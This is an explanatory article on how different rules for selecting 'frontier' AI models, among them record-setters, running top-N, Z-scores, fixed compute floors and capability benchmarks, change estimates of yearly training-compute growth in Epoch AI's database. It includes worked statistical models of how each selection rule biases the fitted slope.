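# How the Definition of a Frontier Model Changes Estimates of Training-Compute Growth

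## Training compute, growth rates and the word "frontier"

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its training run is the largest known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models.

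Analysts usually state this growth as a yearly multiple, such as 4x or 5x. The multiple depends on which models they count as "frontier". On the same Epoch data for 2010 to May 2024, one definition gives 3.7x a year and another gives 5.3x.

### Estimating training compute

Some developers publish a model's total training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the two main ways analysts estimate it when developers do not.

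One way is to count the operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter (the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model). That is the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The backward pass involves two calculations, each about as long as the forward pass, so it costs four operations per parameter where the forward pass costs two. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

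training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the model goes through the same text twice, the tokens count twice. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, and only that part counts.

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It falls well short of 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, puts the typical range for large training runs at 30 to 50 percent. Epoch prefers to count operations when it has the details, since the hardware method often involves guessing utilization.

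Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, is one of the few very large models that allow both calculations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total that Meta reports. The hardware method uses the 30.84 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s listed in Meta's model card. Each chip ran at about 400 trillion operations a second, about 40 percent of NVIDIA's stated peak of 989 trillion for the number format used. Multiplying the hours by 3,600 seconds and by 400 trillion gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The two results differ by about a sixth, which is small compared with the uncertainty in most entries.

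Epoch labels its compute estimates by how uncertain they are. An estimate labeled "confident" should have a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value, one labeled "likely" within a factor of 10, and one labeled "speculative" within a factor of about 30. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because Epoch had to reconstruct the model's training time and hardware from secondhand reports. For some models Epoch has even less information, so it infers their compute by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

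Epoch's totals also normally exclude the trial runs that developers often use to find good settings, because papers rarely report them. The convention of counting only the final training run goes back to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). The totals therefore don't measure all the compute a company uses for research.

### Why forecasters track it

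Models trained with more compute have tended to perform better, and compute can be measured in the same units for a 2012 image classifier and a 2025 chatbot. In its 2024 analysis of compute trends, Epoch AI called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have" and attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. Another Epoch AI forecast, of how many models will exceed given amounts of compute, uses investment in the largest training run as one of its three inputs. An official assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, treats the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centers as a sign of commitment to the compute trends that its previous edition anticipated.

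### From dated estimates to a growth factor

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year traces an ever steeper curve on an ordinary graph. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis is a factor of ten, it traces a straight line. A log-linear fit makes use of this. The analyst plots each model by release date and by the logarithm of its compute, then finds the straight line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the points:

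log10(compute) = a + b × release date in years

The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, by which compute grows each year, so the annual growth factor is 10^b. For example, Grok 4 used about 1,600 times the compute of GPT-3 and came out 5.1 years later. The base-10 logarithm of 1,600 is 3.2, and dividing it by 5.1 years gives 0.63 OOM a year, or 4.2x. A regression estimates the slope from all the selected models at once, so the result doesn't depend on a single pair.

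People also quote growth as a doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

| Growth factor | Doubling time | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| 4x a year | 6.0 months | 0.60 |
| 5x a year | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| 7x a year | 4.3 months | 0.85 |

The 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues gives slopes to one decimal place, so a slope of "0.7 OOM a year" could be anything from 4.5x to 5.6x a year. Its doubling times have an extra digit, so converting them to annual growth introduces less rounding error.

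Epoch AI ran a log-linear regression on 428 notable models released since 2010 and found that training compute grew 4.7x a year, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. (The rate in the text above the chart is 4.4x.) Release date accounted for 60 percent of the variation in the logarithm of compute. Compute varied widely even among models released in the same year. Among the 2023 models in the data set, PeptideBERT, a small biology model, used 4.9 × 10^16 FLOP and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 5 × 10^25, about a billion times as much.

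### Epoch AI's database and its notable models

Nearly all the estimates in this debate draw on Epoch's database. It began as the 123 "milestone" systems that Sevilla and colleagues compiled for their paper, and by November 2026 it held over 3,700 models. Many of these are minor or have no compute estimate, so analysts commonly start from the subset that Epoch marks as notable.

Under the current criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets any one of several tests:

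- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognized benchmark;
- comparable historical significance;
- a judgment by Epoch's staff that the model matters as much as those that pass the other tests.

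These tests have changed over time. The 2022 paper set a threshold of 1,000 citations, which still appears on Epoch AI's page for the database, and had no cost test. Adding a cost test matters for trend estimates because training cost and training compute are correlated. A model can now qualify as notable largely because it used a lot of compute, and the cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model. Even the broad set of notable models is therefore partly selected by compute.

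Coverage is also uneven, with the best coverage for language and vision models since 2018 and little before 2010. As of June 2026, the database had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from 2010 onward. Epoch aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months, so the most recent part of any graph tends to include too few small models.

### Intervals and scores

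Fitting a slope leaves open how precise the estimate is and whether a straight line was the right shape to fit.

Most work on compute trends uses the bootstrap to estimate how precise the growth rates are. If an analyst has selected 100 models, the computer draws 100 times at random from that list, returning each model after drawing it, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. It fits a new line to the resulting sample and repeats the procedure, typically 1,000 times. The 90 percent bootstrap interval is the range that holds the middle 90 percent of the slopes. Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between one half and two to allow for errors in the estimates, and they reported 95 percent intervals, which are wider than 90 percent intervals on the same data.

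Estimates based on few models or a short period have wide intervals. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024, with an interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. For the period after February 2022 alone, the estimate was 4.4x, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. The bootstrap resamples only from the list of models the analyst has already chosen, so a narrow interval means that the slope is stable for those models. It does not reflect how a different selection rule would change the estimate.

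For the shape of the trend, Epoch relies largely on the Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC. A more flexible curve will always follow the points at least as closely as a simpler one, so closeness alone is a poor guide. BIC adds a penalty for each adjustable quantity in the curve:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of adjustable quantities, n is the number of models and L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the data are if the curve is correct. Lower scores are better. For notable models, Epoch's straight line scored 1,351.9 and a line with one change of slope scored 1,358.1, so the bend did not improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for its extra adjustable quantities. The preference was weak, since the bent line scored better in 42 percent of bootstrap samples.

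BIC ranks curves fitted to the same set of models. Changing the definition of the frontier changes that set, so BIC can't be used to choose between definitions.

### No natural boundary

"Frontier models" usually means the most advanced models of their time. That definition is too vague for a regression, and there is no natural cut-off in the data. Among the 2024 models on Epoch's list of notable models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B used the most training compute, both at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The next models used 3.6, 3.0, 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the values continue down past 10^24, each less than twice the next. Any cut-off is therefore a convention, whether it selects a fixed number of the largest models or every model above some level of compute.

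The definition of "frontier" can greatly change the growth estimate, and so can the choice of statistic. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on strategic competition between states, took the median training compute of notable models in each year and found that it grew 48x from 2023 to 2024, then 1.35x from 2024 to 2025. The largest models showed nearly the opposite pattern. In Epoch's data, the highest training compute fell from 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 to 3.8 × 10^25 in 2024, then jumped to 5 × 10^26 in 2025 with Grok 4. Someone looking only at the medians would conclude that growth nearly stopped in 2025, even though the record rose tenfold that year.

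A regression over several years is much steadier than yearly medians or single records, but it still requires choosing which models to include. Epoch AI's current headline estimate, in *Trends in AI* (updated November 5, 2026), is that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives the 90 percent interval as 4x to 6x. "Frontier" here means the top five models, whereas Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the documentation for the same database, defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released. The estimate also covers only language models and starts in 2020.

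## The rules used to pick frontier models

A selection rule takes a list of models, each with a release date and a compute estimate, and selects those that meet a threshold as frontier models. Under most rules the threshold rises as larger models come out, but under some it stays fixed.

The end of 2024 is a convenient date for comparing thresholds because Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, had held the training-compute record for a year by then.

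Some selection happens before the rule is applied. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) excluded fine-tuned versions of models already on its list to avoid counting the same costs twice. When Epoch AI compared Chinese models with the rest, it started from its full database instead of the notable models, because Chinese models had been less likely to meet the notability criteria. It also removed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero by hand. These Go-playing programs, which DeepMind built in 2017, used far more compute than other systems of their time, most of it to simulate games.

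### Measuring from the record

The strictest rule keeps a model only if it used more training compute than every model released before it. At the end of 2024, a new model needed more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP to qualify.

Sevilla and colleagues tried this rule in an appendix to their 2022 paper but cautioned against fitting trends to the results. They wrote that such trends "are likely to be dominated by outliers" and reflect expensive attempts to push the state of the art more than the general rise in compute. For example, they counted seven record-setting models between 2016 and 2022 with the two AlphaGo programs in the data, and nine without them, because models that had fallen short of the AlphaGo records then became record-setters. They still found the exercise informative, and said in a footnote that the most compute-intensive models arguably deserve the most attention because they are the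 most likely to advance the frontier.

Records are also scarce. Sevilla and colleagues found only 26 between 1952 and 2022, excluding the AlphaGo programs. Epoch AI said it avoided using the single largest model in its comparison with China because the data set would have been very small.

Charts still use a version of this rule. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* plots the running maximum of Epoch's estimates month by month, most recently for August 2026. This differs slightly from a list of record-setting models because the chart repeats the old record in any month without a new one. A line fitted to the monthly values would therefore count a long-standing record many times.

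A looser rule also includes models that come reasonably close to the record. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, kept only models that used "at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder". To test whether growth among the largest models was slowing, Lohn fitted both a straight line and a kinked line to the selected models. At the end of 2024, the rule's threshold was 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's compute.

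In a footnote to its 2024 analysis of compute trends, Epoch AI worded Lohn's rule differently, as covering models "within 10% of the compute of the previous record holder". Epoch presumably meant the same rule, but "within 10%" normally means at least 90 percent of the record, which would have set the threshold at 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The seven largest notable models of 2024, which used between 2.1 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, all pass Lohn's rule but would fail the footnote's version. Trying to reproduce Lohn's result from the footnote would therefore mean using something close to the record-setting rule.

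Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, generalized the idea. They were forecasting how many models would fall under AI regulation, and they defined "frontier-connected thresholds" as bands below the largest training run to date. A model qualifies if

compute ≥ largest run so far × 10^(−b)

where b is the width of the band in orders of magnitude. They used widths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 OOM, which correspond to about 32, 10 and 3 percent of the largest run. The middle band is therefore Lohn's rule under another name.

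Kumar and Manning also sketched how a regulator might apply such a rule. At the start of a three-month period, the regulator would note the largest existing model. Any model trained during the period would face extra reporting requirements if it came within 1 OOM of that model or exceeded it. Keeping the threshold fixed for three months gives developers some notice, but it also means the threshold lags behind the newest record.

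The largest training run of the year is usually also the largest to date, but in 2024 it wasn't. Kumar and Manning took GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP as the largest training run for 2024, although Gemini 1.0 Ultra had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP the year before. A band of one order of magnitude would start at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP if measured from the largest run of the year, or 5 × 10^24 FLOP if measured from the largest to date.

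### Measuring from the rest of the field

The Z-score rule compares each model with others from around the same time. For each model, Sevilla and colleagues calculated

z = (log compute of the model − mean log compute) / standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over models released near it. A model with z above 0.76 counted as "large-scale". If the mean for some period were 10^22 FLOP and the standard deviation 1.5 OOM, the bar would stand 0.76 × 1.5 = 1.14 OOM above the mean, at about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the logarithms followed a bell curve, about 22 percent of models would clear it.

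The authors looked at the graph to decide which models seemed exceptionally large, then chose a threshold of 0.76 because it would select those models automatically, not because the number has any special statistical meaning. They called the choice intuitive and the justification *post hoc*. They also named 13 models, including DALL-E, Megatron-LM and OpenAI Five, that could reasonably go on either side of the line. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raised the number of large-scale models from 20 to 26, and lowering it to 0.54 raised it to 32, with small effects on the slope.

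"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" (2022) used the high threshold to study unusually large projects separately from ordinary ones. It argued that around late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, some companies had started to spend far more on training than the earlier trend would have predicted. It applied the threshold only to models from about 2016 onward. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis treated the same threshold as its previous definition of a frontier model and applied it to the whole period from 2010 to May 2024. The 3.7x a year that Epoch reports for its old definition comes from this extended version.

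The comparison window is also uncertain. In the text of their methods appendix, Sevilla and colleagues compare each model with others published within 1.5 years of it, a three-year span. The table of definitions on the same page uses 2 years, a four-year span. Epoch's later footnote says "any 2 year period window", which could mean a span of only two years. Compute was growing several-fold a year, so a wider window includes models with a wider range of compute, which changes both the mean and the standard deviation. The number of large-scale models also differs between the paper's tables, with 16 for September 2015 to 2022 in one and 19 or 20 for the shorter period from 2016 in others. The threshold is "above 0.76" in the text and "0.76 or above" in the table, but this matters much less because few models will score exactly 0.76.

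Because the window extends in both directions, a model's score also depends on the models released after it. A model released last month has only half a window, so its status can change over the next year or two as newer models come out.

Cottier and colleagues considered related rules for their study of training costs. A quantile rule keeps a set share of the models, ranked by compute. A distance-from-trend rule fits a line through all the models and keeps those furthest above it (the top 20 percent in their test). They found that the distance-from-trend rule left out many early models and gave a flatter cost trend than the other methods, which they attributed to "an artificially flat floor" on the models that could qualify.

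Their main objection also applies to the Z-score, because models far below the frontier help set the threshold. If Epoch's staff added many small academic models to the database, the mean and spread would shift, and a large model near the threshold could gain or lose its frontier status even though nobody had learned anything new about it.

### Running top N

The running top N avoids this by ranking models. A model qualifies if fewer than N earlier models used more training compute. It stays on the list permanently, so GPT-3 still counts as a frontier model of 2020 even though dozens of later models have used more compute. The resulting list is much longer than a list of the ten largest models today.

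Cottier and colleagues counted a model as frontier if its training compute was among the ten largest when it was released. This selected 41 of the 276 models in their database released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. They argued that the rule only requires the database to contain the frontier models, however many smaller models it includes. They chose ten to get a large enough sample while staying near the frontier, and reported similar growth in costs when they used the top 3, 5 or 20.

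Epoch AI adopted the same rule for its 2024 analysis. It called the new definition simpler than the Z-score and less sensitive to outliers and low-compute models. It also said the top ten better matched what its researchers intuitively considered frontier models. Intuition had also guided the choice of 0.76 in 2022, but a running top ten is easier for an outsider to reproduce because the only number to choose is N. Epoch says it tested values of N from 1 to 20, though its table of results starts at 5. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which split compute growth into faster chips, more chips and longer training, compared 5, 10 and 15. The slope changed little in each case.

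The top-five rule resists outliers because it depends on rank. At the end of 2024, the five largest notable models had used 5.0, 3.8, 3.8, 3.6 and 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so a new model needed more than 3.0 × 10^25 to enter the top five. If the next release had been Grok 4, with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for a new record would have risen tenfold, and so would Lohn's threshold. The top-five threshold would have risen only from 3.0 to 3.6 × 10^25.

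One weakness of the rule is that the first N models on any list qualify automatically, however small they are. This matters little for the field as a whole, which has records going back to the 1950s, but it matters more when analysts rank models within a smaller group. Epoch AI did so for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, keeping models that were among a company's ten largest when they came out. Epoch also had to decide which models belonged to each company. It counted Google Brain and DeepMind together even before their 2023 merger. For OpenAI, it left out the model from the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training method, partly because the paper predated the company's official start.

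Epoch's headline figure of 5x a year comes from another such group, the top five language models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* sets out a procedure for selecting frontier language models:

1. Keep the models whose listed domains include language.
2. Of these, keep the ones that ranked in the top five by training compute when they were published.
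3. Drop everything released before 2020.

This left 42 models. In the comparison with China, Epoch AI reversed the order. It first found the running top ten in each group of countries across all kinds of AI, then removed models that were neither language models nor multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text).

The order of filtering and ranking affects which models are included. A 2018 language model that ranked third among language models but 25th among all models is included only if the language filter is applied first. In the China comparison, Epoch ranked models before filtering to exclude pre-2020 language models that were still catching up with the rest of the field. Starting the series in 2020 also removes most of these models.

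Small differences in how the start date is worded can change which models are included. Epoch AI also used the top five language models to estimate how long frontier training runs last, but described them as "released after 2020". Read literally, that would exclude GPT-3, which came out in May 2020 and was the largest language model of that year.

The general definition on Epoch AI's database page has also changed. On September 18, 2025, the page defined frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released. The number was still ten in a copy of the page from July 28, 2026, but it was five by October 8 and remained five on November 23. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a clarification of the criterion for the frontier label on May 2, 2025, more than a year before the change from ten to five. In a paper, "frontier models as defined by Epoch AI" could therefore refer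 to the top ten or the top five, depending on which version of the page the paper used.

### Fixed floors

A fixed floor selects every model above a constant amount of compute, whatever its date. Such floors are common in regulation. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework used 10^26 FLOP to define "controlled models". Developers can work out in advance whether a planned model will exceed a fixed floor, without knowing what their competitors are training.

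Epoch AI labels models above 10^23 FLOP "large-scale" and calls the figure a "static threshold". The 2022 paper used the same label for models that passed the Z-score rule, so "large-scale" has two meanings in work on essentially one database. Epoch describes the cutoff as "over" 10^23 on the database page and "at least" 10^23 in its documentation, a difference that affects only models recorded at exactly 10^23.

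A fixed compute floor gradually stops identifying frontier models as the largest training runs grow. In the historical data that Kumar and Manning used to check their forecasts, the number of models above 10^23 FLOP rose from 2 in 2020 to 54 in 2023. The number within one order of magnitude of the largest run rose from 7 to 11 over the same years, with a peak of 19 in 2021. By the end of 2024, the largest training run was 500 times the 10^23 FLOP floor, so a model could easily exceed the floor without being near the frontier.

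The count also becomes less reliable as the frontier moves further above an old compute floor. Smaller models are less likely to meet Epoch AI's notability criteria or to have public documentation, as Epoch notes in its projections, so a growing share of the models that pass the floor will be missing from the data.

A compute floor is practical when information is poor, because the analyst only has to decide whether a model exceeds it. Epoch AI includes GPT-4.1 in its list of models over 10^25 FLOP without giving a figure, because the model outperformed GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimates at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and OpenAI had more hardware by then. This is enough to count GPT-4.1, but not to include it in a regression, which requires a compute value for each model.

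### Selecting by capability

A capability-based rule counts a model as frontier if its benchmark results match or come close to the best so far, however much compute it used. This follows the ordinary use of "frontier", which refers to what models can do. Epoch's criteria for notable models include a mild version of this rule, since state-of-the-art performance is one way for a model to qualify as notable.

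A stricter version could use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI tracks an "ECI frontier" on its trends page and reports that it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* places GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a related cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch uses these frontiers to track capabilities. To get a compute trend, an analyst would fit a line to the training compute of the models near the top of the index.

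Selecting frontier models by benchmark performance would resolve some of the odd cases that arise under compute-based rules. A language benchmark would exclude AlphaGo Zero regardless of how much compute it used, and would let an efficiently trained model qualify with comparatively little.

The rule's main drawback is that, unlike a compute ranking, it can't be applied as far back as 2010, because a 2012 image classifier and a 2026 chatbot have no benchmark in common. The threshold could also change without any new release if Epoch revised how it calculates the index.

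Selecting models by benchmark score also risks circularity, because Epoch AI inferred the training compute of Gemini 1.5 Pro and several other models from such scores. If an analyst plots these estimates for models selected by score, part of the trend will reflect the method of inference. For now, capability is therefore better used to check a compute-based list than to replace it.

### The rules side by side

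The last column of the table covers only the bar. An extreme model that qualifies is still included in the fit, so it can change the slope even if it doesn't change the bar.

| Rule | Moving or fixed bar | Bar at the end of 2024 | Dependence on how many models the database holds | Effect of one extreme value on the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | Moving | Above 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Low, if the largest models are present | Very large: shuts out later models until one exceeds it |
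| At least 10% of the previous record (a 1 OOM band) | Moving | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Low for the bar, moderate for the number of models that pass | Large: the bar rises in proportion |
| Band of 0.5 OOM | Moving | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Low for the bar, fairly low for the number that pass | Large: the bar rises in proportion |
| Band of 1.5 OOM | Moving | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Low for the bar, higher for the number that pass | Large: the bar rises in proportion |
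| Z-score above 0.76 | Moving | Depends on all models in the window | High | Moderate: shifts the mean and the spread |
| Quantile or distance from trend | Moving | Depends on all models in the comparison | High | Usually small in a large data set |
| Running top 10 | Moving | About 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Low, if the largest models are present | Small: takes one of ten places |
| Running top 5, language models | Moving | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Low, if the largest language models are present | Small: takes one of five places |
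| Fixed floor | Fixed | 10^23, 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | Grows as the frontier leaves the floor behind | None |
| Capability-based | Moving | A benchmark score, with no set amount of compute | Depends on which models have benchmark results | None from extreme compute, large from an extreme score |

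## Why the selection rule changes the measured slope

These rules would give different slopes even if training compute grew at a single steady rate. A hypothetical field with a known true growth rate shows how large the differences can be.

### A field with one true growth rate

Suppose the logarithm of compute for models released at time t follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with

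mean = m + g × t

standard deviation = s(t)

Here g is the growth in the typical model's training compute, in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, and s(t) is the spread, also in OOM. Developers release n(t) models a year, each an independent draw from the curve. The examples below set g at 0.613, or 4.1x a year, to match Epoch's estimate for all notable models.

A line fitted to all the models has slope g on average, even if later years have more releases or a different spread, because the models still scatter around the same line. The slope can change if the kind of model that enters the data changes. Sevilla and colleagues considered adding less-cited papers, whose models tend to use less compute. Adding them evenly across the years would lower the line without changing its slope. But obscure papers from decades ago are harder to find than recent ones, so the additions would probably cluster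 at the recent end. For the years before 2010, they expected this to make the doubling time slightly longer.

Under the Z-score rule, the models that pass sit a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean. With the threshold at 0.76, they average 1.34 standard deviations above it, so

slope under the Z-score rule = g + 1.34 × yearly change in s

If the spread in training compute across models stays constant, the selection rule gives the same slope as a fit to all models. If the spread narrowed from 1.8 to 1.5 orders of magnitude over ten years, the rule would give growth of 3.7x a year when the typical model's compute was growing 4.1x a year. In Epoch's data, the old Z-score definition also gives a lower slope than a fit to all notable models.

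The threshold is also lower for the newest models, because their window includes only earlier releases. If that half-window covers 1.5 years, the neighbors of a model released on the last day are nine months older on average, and their mean is 0.46 OOM lower than a full window's mean. Smaller models can therefore qualify at the recent end, which flattens the slope slightly.

### The yearly maximum

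The largest model of the year depends on how many models came out. Measure each draw in standard deviations from the mean, and let Φ(x) be the chance that one draw falls below x. The chance that all n draws fall below x is Φ(x)^n. The expected maximum follows from this:

e(n) = n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve. According to Michelen (2019), in *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls*, this integral appears to have no closed form for general n, so analysts compute it numerically. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. The blog post *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) offers a check. Its expected gaps between the largest and smallest draws are 3.078 and 5.015, twice the expected maximum in each case, as they should be for a symmetric curve.

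In the imaginary field, then,

expected yearly maximum = m + g × t + s(t) × e(n(t))

Suppose the spread stays at one OOM while releases rise from 10 to 100 a year over ten years, and the mean rises by 6.13 OOM. The maximum starts 1.54 OOM above the mean and finishes 2.51 OOM above it, so it rises by 7.10 OOM, or 0.71 OOM a year. Training compute therefore grows 4.1x a year for the typical model and 5.1x for the largest, even though all releases in a given year come from the same distribution.

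Textbooks often approximate e(n) by √(2 ln n). SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data* advises against this approximation for small or moderate samples and finds it poor even at n = 1,000. For 10 and 100 draws it gives 2.15 and 3.03, both well above the exact values. But the difference between these two values is nearly the same as the exact difference, so the approximation would still give growth of 5.0x in this example.

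The table shows how the slopes respond to other inputs. In every row, all models together grow 4.1x a year.

| Releases a year, start to end of decade | Spread in OOM, start to end | Z-score above 0.76 | Yearly maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 10 | 1.0 to 1.0 | 4.1x | 4.1x |
| 10 to 20 | 1.0 to 1.0 | 4.1x | 4.4x |
| 10 to 100 | 1.0 to 1.0 | 4.1x | 5.1x |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1.0 to 1.0 | 4.1x | 4.9x |
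| 10 to 10 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 4.8x | 4.9x |
| 10 to 100 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 4.8x | 6.8x |
| 10 to 100 | 1.8 to 1.8 | 4.1x | 6.1x |
| 10 to 100 | 1.8 to 1.5 | 3.7x | 5.2x |

A second tenfold increase in releases raises the maximum less than the first because e(n) flattens as n grows. The slope is steeper only while the number of releases keeps growing. A field with a steady 100 releases a year would have a higher maximum than one with a steady 10, but the two maxima would grow at the same rate.

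The last row gives slopes close to the ones Epoch measured. Many other combinations of spread and release numbers would fit about as well, so the match proves little beyond showing that a single steady process could produce a Z-score slope below the all-model slope and a frontier slope above it.

More releases can't explain most of the growth at the frontier. If the typical model had not grown at all, the rise from 10 to 100 releases a year would have raised the yearly maximum by only 1.25x a year. Krug recounts in *Records in a changing world* that Yang studied the same problem in sports, asking whether a growing population could explain how often athletes break Olympic records. If the number of competitors grows by a factor of *a* from one Games to the next, the chance of a new record approaches (*a* − 1)/*a*. Yang put *a* at about 1.08, which implies a record in any one event at only 7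 percent of Games, far below the actual rate. For AI releases growing tenfold in a decade, the same formula gives a new record in about one year in five.

### Records and the running top N

The yearly maximum compares each model only with others released in the same calendar year. The record and the running top N also compare it with all models from earlier years, so the compute needed to qualify under those two rules can rise but never fall.

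Counting only record-setting models creates an upward slope even in a field with no growth. Suppose ten models are released each year, and the logarithm of their training compute is normally distributed with a fixed mean and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (OOM). The expected record is 1.54 OOM above the mean after one year and 2.51 OOM above it after ten years, when 100 models have been released. The record has risen almost tenfold, although the typical model's compute has not changed.

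In a static field, records soon become scarce. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) gives the standard argument. If models appear in random order, each of the first k is equally likely to be the largest, so the kth has a 1/k chance of setting a record. Among 1,000 models, that gives about 7.5 records on average, so a fit to the record-setting models would rest on very few points.

The same reasoning applies to the running top N. In a static field, the kth model has an N/k chance of entering the list. If it enters, it is equally likely to take any of the N ranks, so its expected compute is the average of the expected values for those ranks. A University of Washington table lists these values for samples of up to 39. When N is ten, the tenth model enters automatically, and its expected compute is the mean. The 20th model, if it enters, averages 0.77 standard deviations above the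 mean, and the 39th averages 1.23. This slope arises entirely because models need less compute to enter the list when there are few earlier models to beat.

Because of growth, the number of recent releases matters much more than the number from ten years ago. With the mean rising 0.613 OOM a year and a spread of one OOM, a new model has a 0.62 percent chance of being more than 2.5 OOM above the current mean. A model from a year earlier had a 0.09 percent chance of exceeding the same level.

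The number of models released each year also determines how selective the rule is. If three come out each year, the ten largest include most of the last few years' models and almost every new release qualifies, whereas if a hundred come out, only the largest qualify. As annual releases increase, the running top N therefore shifts from nearly the full sample to its upper tail.

The bar's position follows from the definition. It sits where the expected number of earlier models above it equals N:

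sum over earlier models of P(model's compute exceeds the bar) = N

In the earlier example, releases rise from 10 to 100 a year and the spread is one OOM. If releases were already growing at the same rate before the example begins, the bar for N = 10 starts 0.65 OOM below the mean, so 74 percent of new models qualify. Ten years later it is 1.08 OOM above the mean, and 14 percent qualify. The average frontier model moves from 0.44 to 1.59 OOM above the mean, which adds 0.115 OOM a year to the slope. The measured slope is 5.3x a year, slightly faster than the growth of the yearly maximum, because the maximum was already well into the upper tail at the start.

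Changing N makes little difference. The top five grow 5.2x a year and the top 20 grow 5.4x, because each list shifts similarly from ordinary models to unusually large ones. Epoch's results also change little with N. However, the close match with Epoch's 5.3x for the top ten depends on choosing a one-OOM spread. With 1.8 OOM, the same calculation gives about 6.5x.

A running top N also hides declines, because its threshold for entry never falls. If developers began training smaller models, few or none would enter the list, and the fitted line would depend on the older, larger ones. The estimated growth rate could slow toward zero but could hardly become negative. An analyst looking for a decline would have to notice that new entries had stopped.

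Lohn's rule and other rules that select models in a band below the record give slopes similar to the record's, because anything that makes record compute grow faster than the typical model's compute also raises the compute a model needs to qualify.

### Fixed floors

A fixed floor has the opposite effect. While the typical model is still far below the floor, only unusually large models pass. As typical compute rises, models of ordinary size pass too, and the gap between the selected group's average and the field's average shrinks.

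Statisticians call this truncation. Estima, which makes econometrics software, explains the bias in terms of errors, meaning how far each point lies above or below the true line. An observation with a low expected value enters the sample only if its error is large and positive, while one with a high expected value can enter even if its error is negative. Errors in the sample therefore tend to fall as the expected value rises, so least squares, the usual line-fitting method, gives a slope that is too close to zero. UCLA's *Truncated regression* warns that ordinary regression does not adjust for truncation and that its coefficients "may be severely biased".

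The size of the bias depends on how far the floor is from the mean. With a spread of one OOM and true growth of 4.1x, the average compute of the models above the floor grows as follows:

| Position of the floor | Share of releases above it | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 OOM above the mean | 2% | 1.2x a year |
| 1 OOM above the mean | 16% | 1.3x a year |
| At the mean | 50% | 1.7x a year |
| 1 OOM below the mean | 84% | 2.4x a year |
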